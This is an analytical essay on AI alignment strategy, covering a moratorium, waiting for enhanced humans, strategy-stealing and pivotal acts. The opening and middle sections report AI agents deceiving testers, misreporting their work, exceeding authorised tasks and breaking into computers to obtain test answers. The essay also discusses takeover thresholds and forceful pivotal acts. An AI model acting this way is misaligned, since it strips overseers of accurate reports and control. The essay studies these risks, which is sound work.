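A month after publishing this account, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. An agent rewarded for getting past obstacles will also get past some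 that the user put there on purpose.

This episode supports both sides of the argument. A newer model from a company with a large alignment programme was worse aligned than its predecessor, in ways the company was already trying to correct. But the problem showed up in tests, and the company acted on the results. Progress also varies by type of fault. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra, the newer model's predecessor, had resisted jailbreaks significantly better than the model before it.

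Anthropic's assessments of its own models show a slight rise in risk. Its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's overall rating for that model as very low, but higher than for anything it released before Mythos Preview, a powerful model from earlier in the year. A more capable model with the same tendencies can do more harm, so a rising rating does not show that alignment training is getting worse, but it does suggest that, by Anthropic's own estimate, improvements in alignment have not fully made up for the growth in ability.

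### Handing the problem to AI

If alignment research has to keep up with AI systems that improve this quickly, AI is an obvious source of labour. OpenAI officially adopted this approach in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence in stages. OpenAI gave the team four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

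OpenAI admitted that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its current methods depended on this supervision. It therefore wanted to use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the models. As a final check, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI also said that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved.

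OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike went to Anthropic, which has since pursued much the same idea. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company observes that frontier models already help to develop their successors and asks whether they can do as much for alignment. Leike also worked on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers on this problem, which is a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help.

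The last experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a trial of the 2023 plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training.

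That is a lot of improvement for little effort, but the stronger model was only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability (158 to 156). A superintelligence would be much further ahead of its supervisors. Sonnet 5 was also improving the model's results in Petri, which produced the final scores, so Petri was no longer an independent test, unlike in the main experiment.

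Soares and Yudkowsky object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Their objection involves two levels of ability: *R*, at which an AI could do the decisive research, and *T*, at which it could take over if it were misaligned. If *R* is below *T*, developers can get the research from a system they can still stop. If *R* is above *T*, they must trust the system before they know how to make it trustworthy. The objection is in effect that *R* is above *T*, and it has some merit, because an AI would have to understand both deception and a superintelligence's makers well to work out how the superintelligence might deceive them.

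Experiments so far have not shown where *R* lies. Opus 4.8 can do useful alignment research and evidently cannot take over the world, but that research consisted of adjusting small models to do better on tests that people had written. The decisive work might require much more ability. The July incident is a reason not to assume that *T* is far away, because agents that nobody would trust to solve alignment could already break into another company's computers.

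The other objection is that people could not check an AI's proposals. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a version that does not require the AI to be hostile. They accept that an AI might sabotage the research, or that nobody might find a solution, but their concern is research that looks convincing and contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Some important tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and on many of these it is hard to tell good work from bad. Developers who miss such an error build the next system confident that it is safe, whereas after a failed search they would know that they had no solution.

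Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, replies to this kind of worry in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He proposes starting with empirical research and having automated researchers use it to improve the means of checking everything else, though he doesn't claim that checking would be easy. They could test ways of using AI to supervise AI, study how training carries over to new situations, make models' internals easier to read, and look for better ways to detect scheming. People would then have better tools for the conceptual questions. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best humans, which requires much less capability than superintelligence.

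This is a good reply to the objection that people would have to judge a finished solution using only their present abilities. It replaces one check that looks impossible with a series of smaller ones, many of which researchers can practise on models they have planted faults in. It is a weaker reply to the objection about *R* and *T*, because it works only if the AI systems that do the decisive research are either too weak to take over or demonstrably trustworthy. Carlsmith writes in the essay's subtitle that "we have a real shot" but could fail in many ways.

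Alignment research may also fall behind capabilities research under Carlsmith's plan. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities work may be easier to automate. A company can judge a more capable AI by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again if an attempt fails, whereas fallible people have to judge whether an AI is aligned. Chen and colleagues are optimistic about automation, but they too think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback is harder to get. Their results cover the easier part of the plan, and they warn that these may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

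### What each side would have predicted

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this evidence, because he predicts disaster on the first critical try. Lower rates of sycophancy in a small model do not contradict that prediction. Agents that break into other people's computers to get a better score seem to support his view, since he expects capable systems to pursue aims their makers did not choose.

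Barak's view fits the record at least as well, because the July incident was the kind of non-fatal accident he expected to come first. It even came fairly close to a scenario Kokotajlo did not expect to see, in which an AI seizes its company's data centre and gets caught. The agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company stopped them, although they were trying to get test answers rather than power. Barak had also admitted that people might waste such warnings. A team at OpenAI saw early signs of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much those signs mattered, and the tests resumed.

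Successful experiments like Chen's can do little to settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists. Suppose pessimists gave such experiments an 80% chance of success and optimists gave them 95%. Someone who started out evenly divided between the two views should now put about 54% on the optimists being right. The evidence counts more heavily against cruder views. The fall in covert actions should change the mind of anyone who thought present-day humans could make no progress on alignment at all, and GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that smarter models would become better aligned without special effort.

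The record of alignment research matters to the debate over a moratorium mainly because it bears on *p*, the chance that research rescues humanity where waiting fails. The record doesn't provide a value of *p* for a superintelligence, but it removes one reason for setting *p* at zero, the claim that present-day researchers never make progress.

To distinguish the two sides more clearly, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new or rare faults will appear in the next generation of AI systems, using only what researchers know about earlier generations. Several accurate forecasts in a row would be direct evidence that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's warning would become more credible if each generation kept surprising its developers. Even a perfect record would come from systems that could not yet take over, so applying those lessons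 to systems that could would still be an extrapolation, but developers would know how often earlier extrapolations had held.

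## If smarter successors could do everything we can, should we leave alignment to them?

Researchers today can evidently do some useful alignment work. A supporter of waiting can accept this and reply that much cleverer people could do the same work and more, so we lose nothing by leaving it to them. This reply resembles a well-known proof in game theory, in which one player does at least as well as another by copying him. The proof is sound, but it depends on conditions that the case for waiting does not obviously meet.

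### Nash's proof for Hex

Piet Hein, a Danish poet and scientist, invented the board game Hex in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash rediscovered it at Princeton a few years later. Two players take turns to place a stone on any empty cell of a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Blue, who moves first, tries to join the left and right sides with an unbroken chain of blue stones, while Red tries to join the top and bottom. Nash showed that Blue can always win, however large the board. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, give the proof in roughly these steps:

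1. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw.
2. Hex is finite and involves no chance or hidden information. In a game like this without draws, one player must have a winning strategy, meaning a complete plan that wins whatever the opponent does.
3. Suppose that Red has one.
4. Blue places his first stone anywhere and then pretends that it is not there. He treats Red's first move as the opening of the game and replies as Red's own strategy would, with the colours swapped and the board reflected to match.
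5. If the strategy tells Blue to play where the ignored stone already stands, he plays on any other empty cell and ignores that stone instead.
6. An extra stone cannot hurt Blue, so he wins.
7. Both players cannot win, so Red has no winning strategy after all, and Blue must have one.

This is the strategy-stealing argument, and it depends on step 6. An extra blue stone can complete a blue chain but never break one. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives two reasons the argument works for Hex: the game is symmetrical between the players, and it has no zugzwangs, positions where a player would rather not move. Chess has zugzwangs, so Nash's proof can't be used to show that White can at least draw.

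Lagarias and Sleator also study misère Hex, in which a player who completes a chain loses. They prove that Blue wins if each side of the board has an even number of cells, and Red wins if the number is odd. This differs from what one might expect, which is that an extra stone is a burden and so Red always wins. They point out that in this game it is not clear in advance whether an extra stone helps or hurts.

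Nash's proof also doesn't show Blue which moves to make. Proving that the shortest winning chain Blue can guarantee on a five-by-five board has seven stones took a whole paper, *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026). When *On the combinatorial value of Hex positions* appeared in 2021, nobody knew a winning strategy for boards of eleven by eleven or larger. Copying alone only saves Blue from losing, and he wins because Hex has no draws. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (Hamkins and Leonessi, 2022) proves that on an infinite board, where draws are possible, either player can force one.

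### Copying an AI's strategy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, applied the idea to competition between people and AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considers the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and positions useful for almost any goal their owner might later choose.

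Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, divided among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep about 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. It is less rigorous than Nash's proof because many players act at once and compete for shares, and Taylor's theorems cover only fairly special games.

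Christiano does not claim that the assumption is true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, if people cannot align AI, an unaligned AI can think in ways they cannot copy. People are also fragile. An AI that needs neither air nor food can threaten to make the world unlivable, and people cannot make the same threat in return. People may also coordinate badly, or care too little about the distant future to compete for it. In the comments under the post, Christiano worried particularly about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

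Wei Dai, who had questioned MIRI's confidence about the difficulty of alignment, raised a further objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He argued that humans may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. In his example, someone playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is taking up better positions, but cannot do the same without handing every decision to a program of their own that simply plays to win. Dai feared that an AI that deferred to its user's judgement would be limited by that judgement and would lose to an AI without that limit.

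Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would use everything an unaligned AI knew about which resources were useful, and that its user would only have to recognise that such resources were worth having. This is a partial answer, since people often accept advice they could not have worked out for themselves. But it assumes an aligned AI at least as clever as the unaligned one. Dai is right that without such an AI, the freedom to copy a strategy is worth little to someone who cannot follow it.

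### The waiting argument

Dai's objection is much weaker when the copier is the cleverer party. A grandmaster can copy a beginner's moves. The waiting argument uses this fact:

1. Enhanced successors could understand and carry out any alignment plan that present-day humans could.
2. They would also have plans that we could not think of or carry out.
3. So leaving alignment to them is never worse than attempting it ourselves.
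4. So present-day humans should hold off.

This argument is a reconstruction. Soares and Yudkowsky recommend waiting because they distrust the judgement of unaided humans, and neither MIRI's footnote 3 nor the supplement to their book derives the advice from strategy-stealing. The argument is still worth testing because it does not assume pessimism about present-day researchers. If it worked, even quite good researchers should wait for better ones.

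An obvious gap in the argument is that successors who could copy our plans might not want to. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us, while *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title. Whichever is right, the argument needs the extra premise that our successors would share our aims. Without that premise, the same four steps would imply that we should leave alignment to any sufficiently clever AI.

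One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's advice to augment human intelligence was a worse version of OpenAI's plan, with people in place of AI. Another replied that augmentation starts with people we presume are aligned and tries to make them smarter, while OpenAI has to align machines that are already smart. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for augmentation depend on what the successors want rather than on their ability to do what we can.

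Some plans also depend on when they are carried out. Successors could repeat an experiment or rediscover a theorem, but they could not persuade the governments of 2027 to sign a treaty, or begin thirty years of work in 2026. In games where strategy-stealing works, it benefits the player who moves first. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) gives the example of Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Suppose the first player bites off only the corner opposite the poison. If the second player has a winning reply, that reply would have removed this corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with it. The earlier player can therefore do whatever the later player could. The argument for waiting instead requires that later people can do whatever earlier people could, which is true only if nothing important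 changes in the meantime.

### Surviving the wait

The most important thing that could change is that humanity might die. Suppose, as Yudkowsky argues, that people get one attempt at a superintelligence and that failure is final. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the attempt succeeds if present-day humans make it now. (The zero distinguishes it from *p*, used earlier for the chance that research rescues humanity where waiting fails.) Let *q* be the chance that enhanced successors succeed, and *S* the chance that humanity survives until they are ready. Waiting beats building now only if

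*S* × *q* > *p*₀.

If the risk of disaster is *r* each year and the wait lasts *n* years, then *S* = (1 − *r*)ⁿ. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. *S* is about 0.55 at a risk of 2% a year for 30 years, and about 0.36 at 5% a year for 20 years. The table shows how good the successors would have to be.

| Our chance if we build now (*p*₀) | *q* needed after 30 years at 2% | *q* needed after 20 years at 5% |
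|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | impossible |

For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, waiting is easily better than building, because if present-day humans have a 1% chance, their successors need only be two or three times as likely to succeed. The choice is much harder for someone who gives present-day humans an even chance, which is roughly what Wei Dai's estimate of the danger implies. But Dai can consistently favour a pause, because a short one lowers *S* only slightly. Five years at 2% a year gives an *S* of about 0.90, so a five-year pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 50% to just over 55%.

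The strategy-stealing argument adds little to this calculation. If successors can copy any plan of ours, then *q* is at least as high as *p*₀. But if *q* only equals *p*₀, waiting gives a chance of *S* × *p*₀, which is worse than *p*₀ whenever the wait carries any risk. For waiting to be better, *q* must be more than 1/*S* times *p*₀, which is about 1.8 times in the 30-year example and 2.8 times in the 20-year one. The fact that successors could do everything we can doesn't show that they would be that much better, so any reason to expect it must come from evidence about how augmentation affects people's judgement.

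The result also depends heavily on who waits. If one careful group holds off while others race ahead, the annual risk might be 20%, which would give humanity about a 1% chance of surviving twenty years. In Hex, this would be like passing while the opponent keeps placing stones. This is why Soares and Yudkowsky want a shutdown first.

The inequality slightly understates the case for waiting because it counts only the final outcome. If *p*₀ is 10%, building now has a 90% chance of killing everyone right away. If we wait, people may live for decades even if disaster eventually follows. Someone who cares about those years could reasonably wait even when *S* × *q* is a little lower than *p*₀.

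If leaving alignment to smarter people were never worse, the enhanced successors should leave it to even smarter people, and nobody would ever do it. Yudkowsky would let augmented people begin once they no longer expect things to work that sometimes don't. The inequality instead suggests waiting another year only if *q* will rise by enough to cover that year's risk. If the risk is 2% a year, a *q* of 50% would have to rise to just over 51% within the year. Once *q* reached 90%, even a guarantee of perfect successors would not justify waiting more than about five more years. Both rules are sensible, but using either means judging how good the successors are and giving up the claim that waiting is never worse.

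### Research during the wait

So far the comparison has been between building a superintelligence now and building one later. Someone who concludes that *S* × *q* is greater than *p*₀ has a good reason not to build one now, and perhaps to support a development ban. But alignment research does not use up humanity's single attempt, so people could continue it throughout the wait and leave the results to their successors.

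Strategy-stealing even gives a reason to prefer this. Suppose two groups of successors are equally clever, but one inherits a library of thirty years of alignment research. The library is like Blue's extra stone, because the group that has it can ignore it and copy any plan of the other group. If knowledge never hurts, the group with the library cannot do worse, and it may do better.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a similar result in 1967, that a person who always chooses the option with the highest expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. So someone who argues for waiting because successors could copy our plans should also accept that successors would do at least as well with our research as without it.

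Yudkowsky says that good enough successors would not need his hints. If so, they would probably have little use for our notes either. One commenter replied that no scientific field has ever required newcomers to work out its foundations themselves. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived the basics of quantum mechanics, but did useful work once they had learned them. Successors one or two steps beyond Einstein would need less teaching, but they would still save time by knowing which ideas had failed and why.

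Research would also be useful if the wait were cut short. In the 30-year example, the wait has a 45% chance of ending in disaster. Suppose that in all of those cases somebody builds a superintelligence early. That builder would have to rely on the alignment methods that existed by then, without any that people had postponed inventing.

A rough calculation combines the two benefits. Suppose that successors without our research have a 60% chance of success. If *S* is 0.55, waiting without doing research ends well about 33% of the time. Now suppose that research raises the successors' chance to 62% and rescues 5% of the cases in which somebody builds early. The total rises to about 36%, and most of the gain comes from the early cases. The less likely humanity is to survive the wait, the more of these cases research could rescue, so advocates of waiting who admit that the wait may fail have a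 particular reason to want research done during it.

### When an extra move hurts

The best defense of the waiting argument is that research can do harm. Some knowledge is more like an extra stone in misère Hex, which may lose the game for the player who has it. The library example depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that only the successors would read the books, that they would read them sensibly, and that writing the books would take no time or resources.

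Misleading our successors is the least plausible way for today's alignment research to do harm. Convincing mistakes in the literature could fool readers, but the reason for waiting was that enhanced people would be much better than us at rejecting them. If a bad paper from 2026 could lead them to disaster, they would not be good enough to trust with a superintelligence anyway.

A bigger worry is that companies that are not waiting can also use published results, which may help them build a dangerous system sooner. In the model, this would mean that research raises the annual risk, *r*. With the figures above, research stops being worthwhile if it raises *r* from 2% to about 2.4%. That increase is fairly small, so the objection is serious, but it needs evidence that research has such an effect. It also applies mainly to results that outsiders can use. Researchers could keep the most dangerous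 results private and still leave them to their successors.

Even harmless research takes up people's time, and some of those people might do more good elsewhere. MIRI made such a judgement in 2024, when it put policy ahead of research. It had also changed priorities in 2013, when it turned from mainly trying to build communities concerned with existential risk, as it had since about 2006, to studying the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents and helping the new alignment field outside MIRI.

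The same could be true of augmentation. If alignment researchers moved into it and shortened the wait, humanity would be more likely to survive until the successors were ready. In the 30-year example, shortening the wait by two years raises the chance of a good ending by a little over one percentage point, while alignment research adds about three. The researchers would have to shorten the wait by almost five years to do as much good as they would by staying in alignment.

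A few hundred people, many of them trained in machine learning and few in genetics or neuroscience, would probably struggle to do that. Money moves between fields more easily than skills do, so the point about scarce resources is better advice for funders than for most researchers. It is also no reason for a government to prohibit alignment research, because a prohibition would not give programmers the skills to work in genetics. A programmer who cannot get a job at an augmentation laboratory does not lengthen the wait by continuing to work on alignment.

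## Does the need for one decisive act make most alignment research worthless?

A pessimist could go further than advising researchers to wait, and argue that most alignment research will never matter, no matter who does it or when. Perhaps only an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal one would end the danger, and present research is nowhere near making an AI that powerful safe. If so, humanity would lose nothing by adopting a moratorium.

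Yudkowsky calls what such an AI would have to do a pivotal act. In the narrow sense, this is a single action that removes, for a long time, the danger of anyone building a lethal AI. His article *Pivotal act*, on the explanatory website Arbital, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, according to the article, researchers were using the term for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

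Yudkowsky warns readers not to stretch the term "pivotal act". He imagines a funder who offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant who wants to write about robotic cars putting truck drivers out of work. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. This is possible, but the paper would be one tiny influence among many, and Yudkowsky wants a term that excludes it. Many people may have missed his warning. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a later post, suggests that most people picked up the term from context and never read his article.

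### Why a weak AI would not do

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky thinks the world needs a pivotal act. Suitable chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A careful developer could build a weak, harmless system, but this would not stop a careless one. The careful developer must therefore use its AI to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one, while it has few or no rivals. His usual example is an AI that sends out nanomachines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. He says that he doesn't advocate this, and that it slightly overstates the power required.

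He then claims that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. If people already knew how to carry out the act, they would not have to wait for an AI, so the AI must know things about the world that they don't, and they cannot check its plan. They could not rehearse the act either, since other people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. So any AI that can perform a pivotal act can also kill everyone, and its builders have to rely on it not wanting to.

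The claim is convincing for the case Yudkowsky has in mind, a single developer acting against unwilling rivals of about the same strength. It is less convincing for things that people know how to do but cannot do quickly enough, or cannot agree to do. People could carry out a century of research, for example, but they could not finish it by next year. An AI that did much of the ordinary research work might shorten that time without using methods people could not follow, though people would still have to catch its mistakes. Governments could in principle stop AI development without any help from AI.

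Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's claim could build an argument for restriction on it:

1. Unless somebody performs a pivotal act, somebody will eventually build a lethal AI.
2. No AI weak enough to be safe can perform one.
3. So alignment research helps only if it can make an AI safe at the level of power a pivotal act requires.
4. Present research will not reach that level.
5. So present research has no value.
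6. So it should give way to whatever else could end the danger.

Yudkowsky asserts the first two steps, and he uses the third when he says that many clever proposals fail once you ask how they would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs. Step 4 is a more confident version of MIRI's view that the field is very unlikely to progress quickly enough. The last two steps are a reconstruction.

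*AGI Ruin* comes closest to step 5 in a remark about interpretability. Yudkowsky considers a case in which researchers can see that an AI is planning to kill people but is still too weak to do it. He writes that this would only let humanity die "with more dignity", because one company would refuse to run the system and another would destroy the world two years later. He does not go on to say that researchers should stop trying to find out what AI systems are planning.

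### How MIRI changed its mind

MIRI made a change that looks like step 6. Until shortly before 2024, it had much more hope in a solution through aligned AI than in a worldwide halt, because a halt would so obviously be difficult to agree on and enforce. According to its 2024 update, MIRI changed its view because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the moderate success of its efforts to communicate with the public had given it more hope in that direction.

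Both reasons came largely from events in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than those staff had expected, and they came to think it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* got the most traffic of any page on the magazine's site for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon writes that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

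MIRI saw only a small chance of success in either policy or alignment research. Bourgon says that policy efforts seem "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knows of seems even less likely to. If governments will not agree to a halt, he wants them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark from late 2021 that people could prepare for a miracle that violated some part of Yudkowsky's model. Bourgon adds that any breakthrough in alignment would probably come from an unexpected direction. People who prepare for such a breakthrough must think one is possible, and MIRI accordingly kept alignment research in its portfolio.

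Pessimism about alignment was still a major reason for the decision. One commenter who appears to speak for MIRI wrote under the update that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. This makes step 4 a good reason for MIRI to put most of its effort elsewhere, but it doesn't make step 5 true.

### From a threshold to zero

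Suppose that making an AI safe enough for a pivotal act takes a certain amount of knowledge, and that anything less is useless. This assumption is extreme, but it resembles Yudkowsky's view. He thinks that practically all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the chance below 5% with slightly more effort.

Nobody knows how many units of research alignment requires. Suppose the number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. If the field has *n* units when it needs them, the chance that it has enough is *n*%. One more unit therefore adds one percentage point, whether it takes the field from 10 to 11 or from 70 to 71. In hindsight only one unit will have made the difference, but researchers cannot know beforehand which one.

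A more pessimistic person gets a smaller number, but still more than zero. Someone who is 90% sure that the requirement is far beyond the field's reach, and otherwise thinks it lies between 1 and 100, should expect a unit to raise the chance of meeting it by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving eight million lives on average. A unit is worth nothing only to someone who is certain that the requirement is out of reach or that the field will meet it anyway.

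Arbital makes the same distinction with a deck of cards. Dealing continues until an ace turns up. Each ace represents a superintelligence, and humanity wants a red one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The unit of research in the example is the second kind of card, so calling it worthless because it is not pivotal contradicts the article that defined the term.

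Yudkowsky says in the article that nobody would need the category if people could put solid numbers on the effect of each project. He proposes it as a rule of thumb for finding the most valuable work, and worries that without it people will drift towards papers they know they can finish. The advice is sensible and may well lead a funder to prefer one kind of alignment research to another. But his own example of a hard and neglected problem, how to describe an AI that can modify itself and provably keep its goals, is an alignment problem.

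A more careful pessimist might be fairly sure that the requirement is large. Suppose it is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 81 to 100, and that the field adds two units a year and has ten years left. The field will reach about 20 units, and one more won't help. But if governments halt AI development and the field gets another 35 years, it will reach 90 units and have a 50% chance of success, and an extra unit produced today would raise that chance to 55%. Even the careful pessimist should therefore value present research in proportion to the chance of a long halt. If that chance is 2%, an extra unit still adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success. This is also roughly why MIRI's hopes for alignment research depend on policy.

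The other defence of step 5 is that present research adds no units at all. MIRI comes close to saying this in the 2024 update, where Bourgon says that most of the field works on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assumes those difficulties away. This objection is more serious than the one about thresholds, because research on the wrong subject would bring nobody closer to a pivotal act, even if we are uncertain how much progress such an act requires.

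Still, Bourgon says "mostly", not "entirely". If one project in twenty adds a unit and nobody can tell which, the average project in the first example adds a twentieth of a percentage point. If somebody can tell which, the remedy is to move people and money to the useful projects, which a moratorium would also stop.

### Critch's objection

So far the argument has assumed that someone must perform a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, rejects a common version of this assumption in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company with a safe, powerful AI should use it to shut down all the others by force. It might do this by hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy hardware, running automated media campaigns to close companies down, or threatening to do so.

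Critch thinks merely planning this would do damage long before the AI existed. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Outsiders would not want to work with the company, and its employees would start to distrust one another as their numbers grew. If they obtained a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees and race harder, partly to keep some control over the future and partly out of fear for their own safety.

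He agrees that the world may need a way to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he does not want AI companies to be the ones planning to build it. He also points out that even if other projects must not build an unsafe AI, it does not follow that the first successful company has to stop them itself. Well before the company has a powerful AI, it will probably develop surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate everyone.

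In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, and takes it as a reason not to rely on an act. He argues that humanity may still need a pivotal outcome, a large change that leaves it much safer, but could reach it through a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out a part. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any machine that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some organisations designed the devices and others installed them in their own countries. Critch thinks that attempting such a process would be safer and more practical than relying on a single act, though he doesn't promise that people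 would manage to coordinate it.

Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank that such measures are frightening, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. This is a real weakness in the proposal, since the immune system is attractive mostly because everybody has already agreed to it. But his objections are to this particular proposal, and a process whose participants really did consent would need much less violence than a company acting alone.

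Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed talk of pivotal processes but objected to discouraging talk of pivotal acts. He compared a good outcome to a lock that needs a very specific key. He also distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from a plan that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a safety-conscious company that waited for committees might do nothing wrong and still lose to a reckless rival. Bensinger expected that once any group knew how to build a powerful AI, such an AI would destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first.

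Another commenter under the sequel answered that people looking for pivotal acts overlook sets of small changes that together alter the course of events, such as a programme that gets 20% more AI developers each year to take safety seriously. This commenter gave deliberately planned pivotal acts about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought that, if the future is saved, there is about the same chance that pivotal processes will be how it happens. They disagree so much about which route could work that neither has grounds for the certainty that step 5 requires.

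A third commenter thought a company's initial attitude hardly mattered, because an aligned AI would persuade its owners to choose whichever was better, a pivotal act or a gentler process. This may be true once an aligned AI exists. But Critch was concerned about the years before that, when competitors have to guess whether a company that plans to disable them will end up with an AI that advises against the plan.

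### Making do with less alignment

A comment under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* makes the most useful point for the value of research by describing a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned AI of unlimited power in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Realistic plans fall between these extremes, and a plan with less of one ability needs more of the other. The commenter thought that any alignment method would fail on a powerful enough AI, and so no advance would solve the problem outright, but that an advance might make a somewhat more powerful AI safe to run.

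This undermines step 3, which assumes a single fixed level below which alignment research is useless. A government that cannot get every country to sign a treaty might need only most of them if it had AI systems that could reliably help detect violations. The level of alignment needed would then be lower for a stronger political coalition than for a weaker one.

In his interpretability example, Yudkowsky assumes that after one company finds that its AI is planning murder and refuses to run it, the next company carries on as before. But the first company could publish what it found. Clear evidence that a working system was planning to kill people is the sort of demonstration that Critch thinks could bring in outsiders. If it failed to persuade them, the obstacle would be political, and researchers would have helped with it even though they were far from aligning anything powerful.

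### Are a ban and augmentation pivotal acts too?

Step 6 is to replace alignment research with something better, but the usual candidates must also meet a threshold to count as pivotal acts. Arbital lists human intelligence enhancement as a potential pivotal act, provided the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively cleverer than anyone alive. An expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points, and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very clever, does not qualify. A gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. So is a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which is more than most supporters of a ban ask for.

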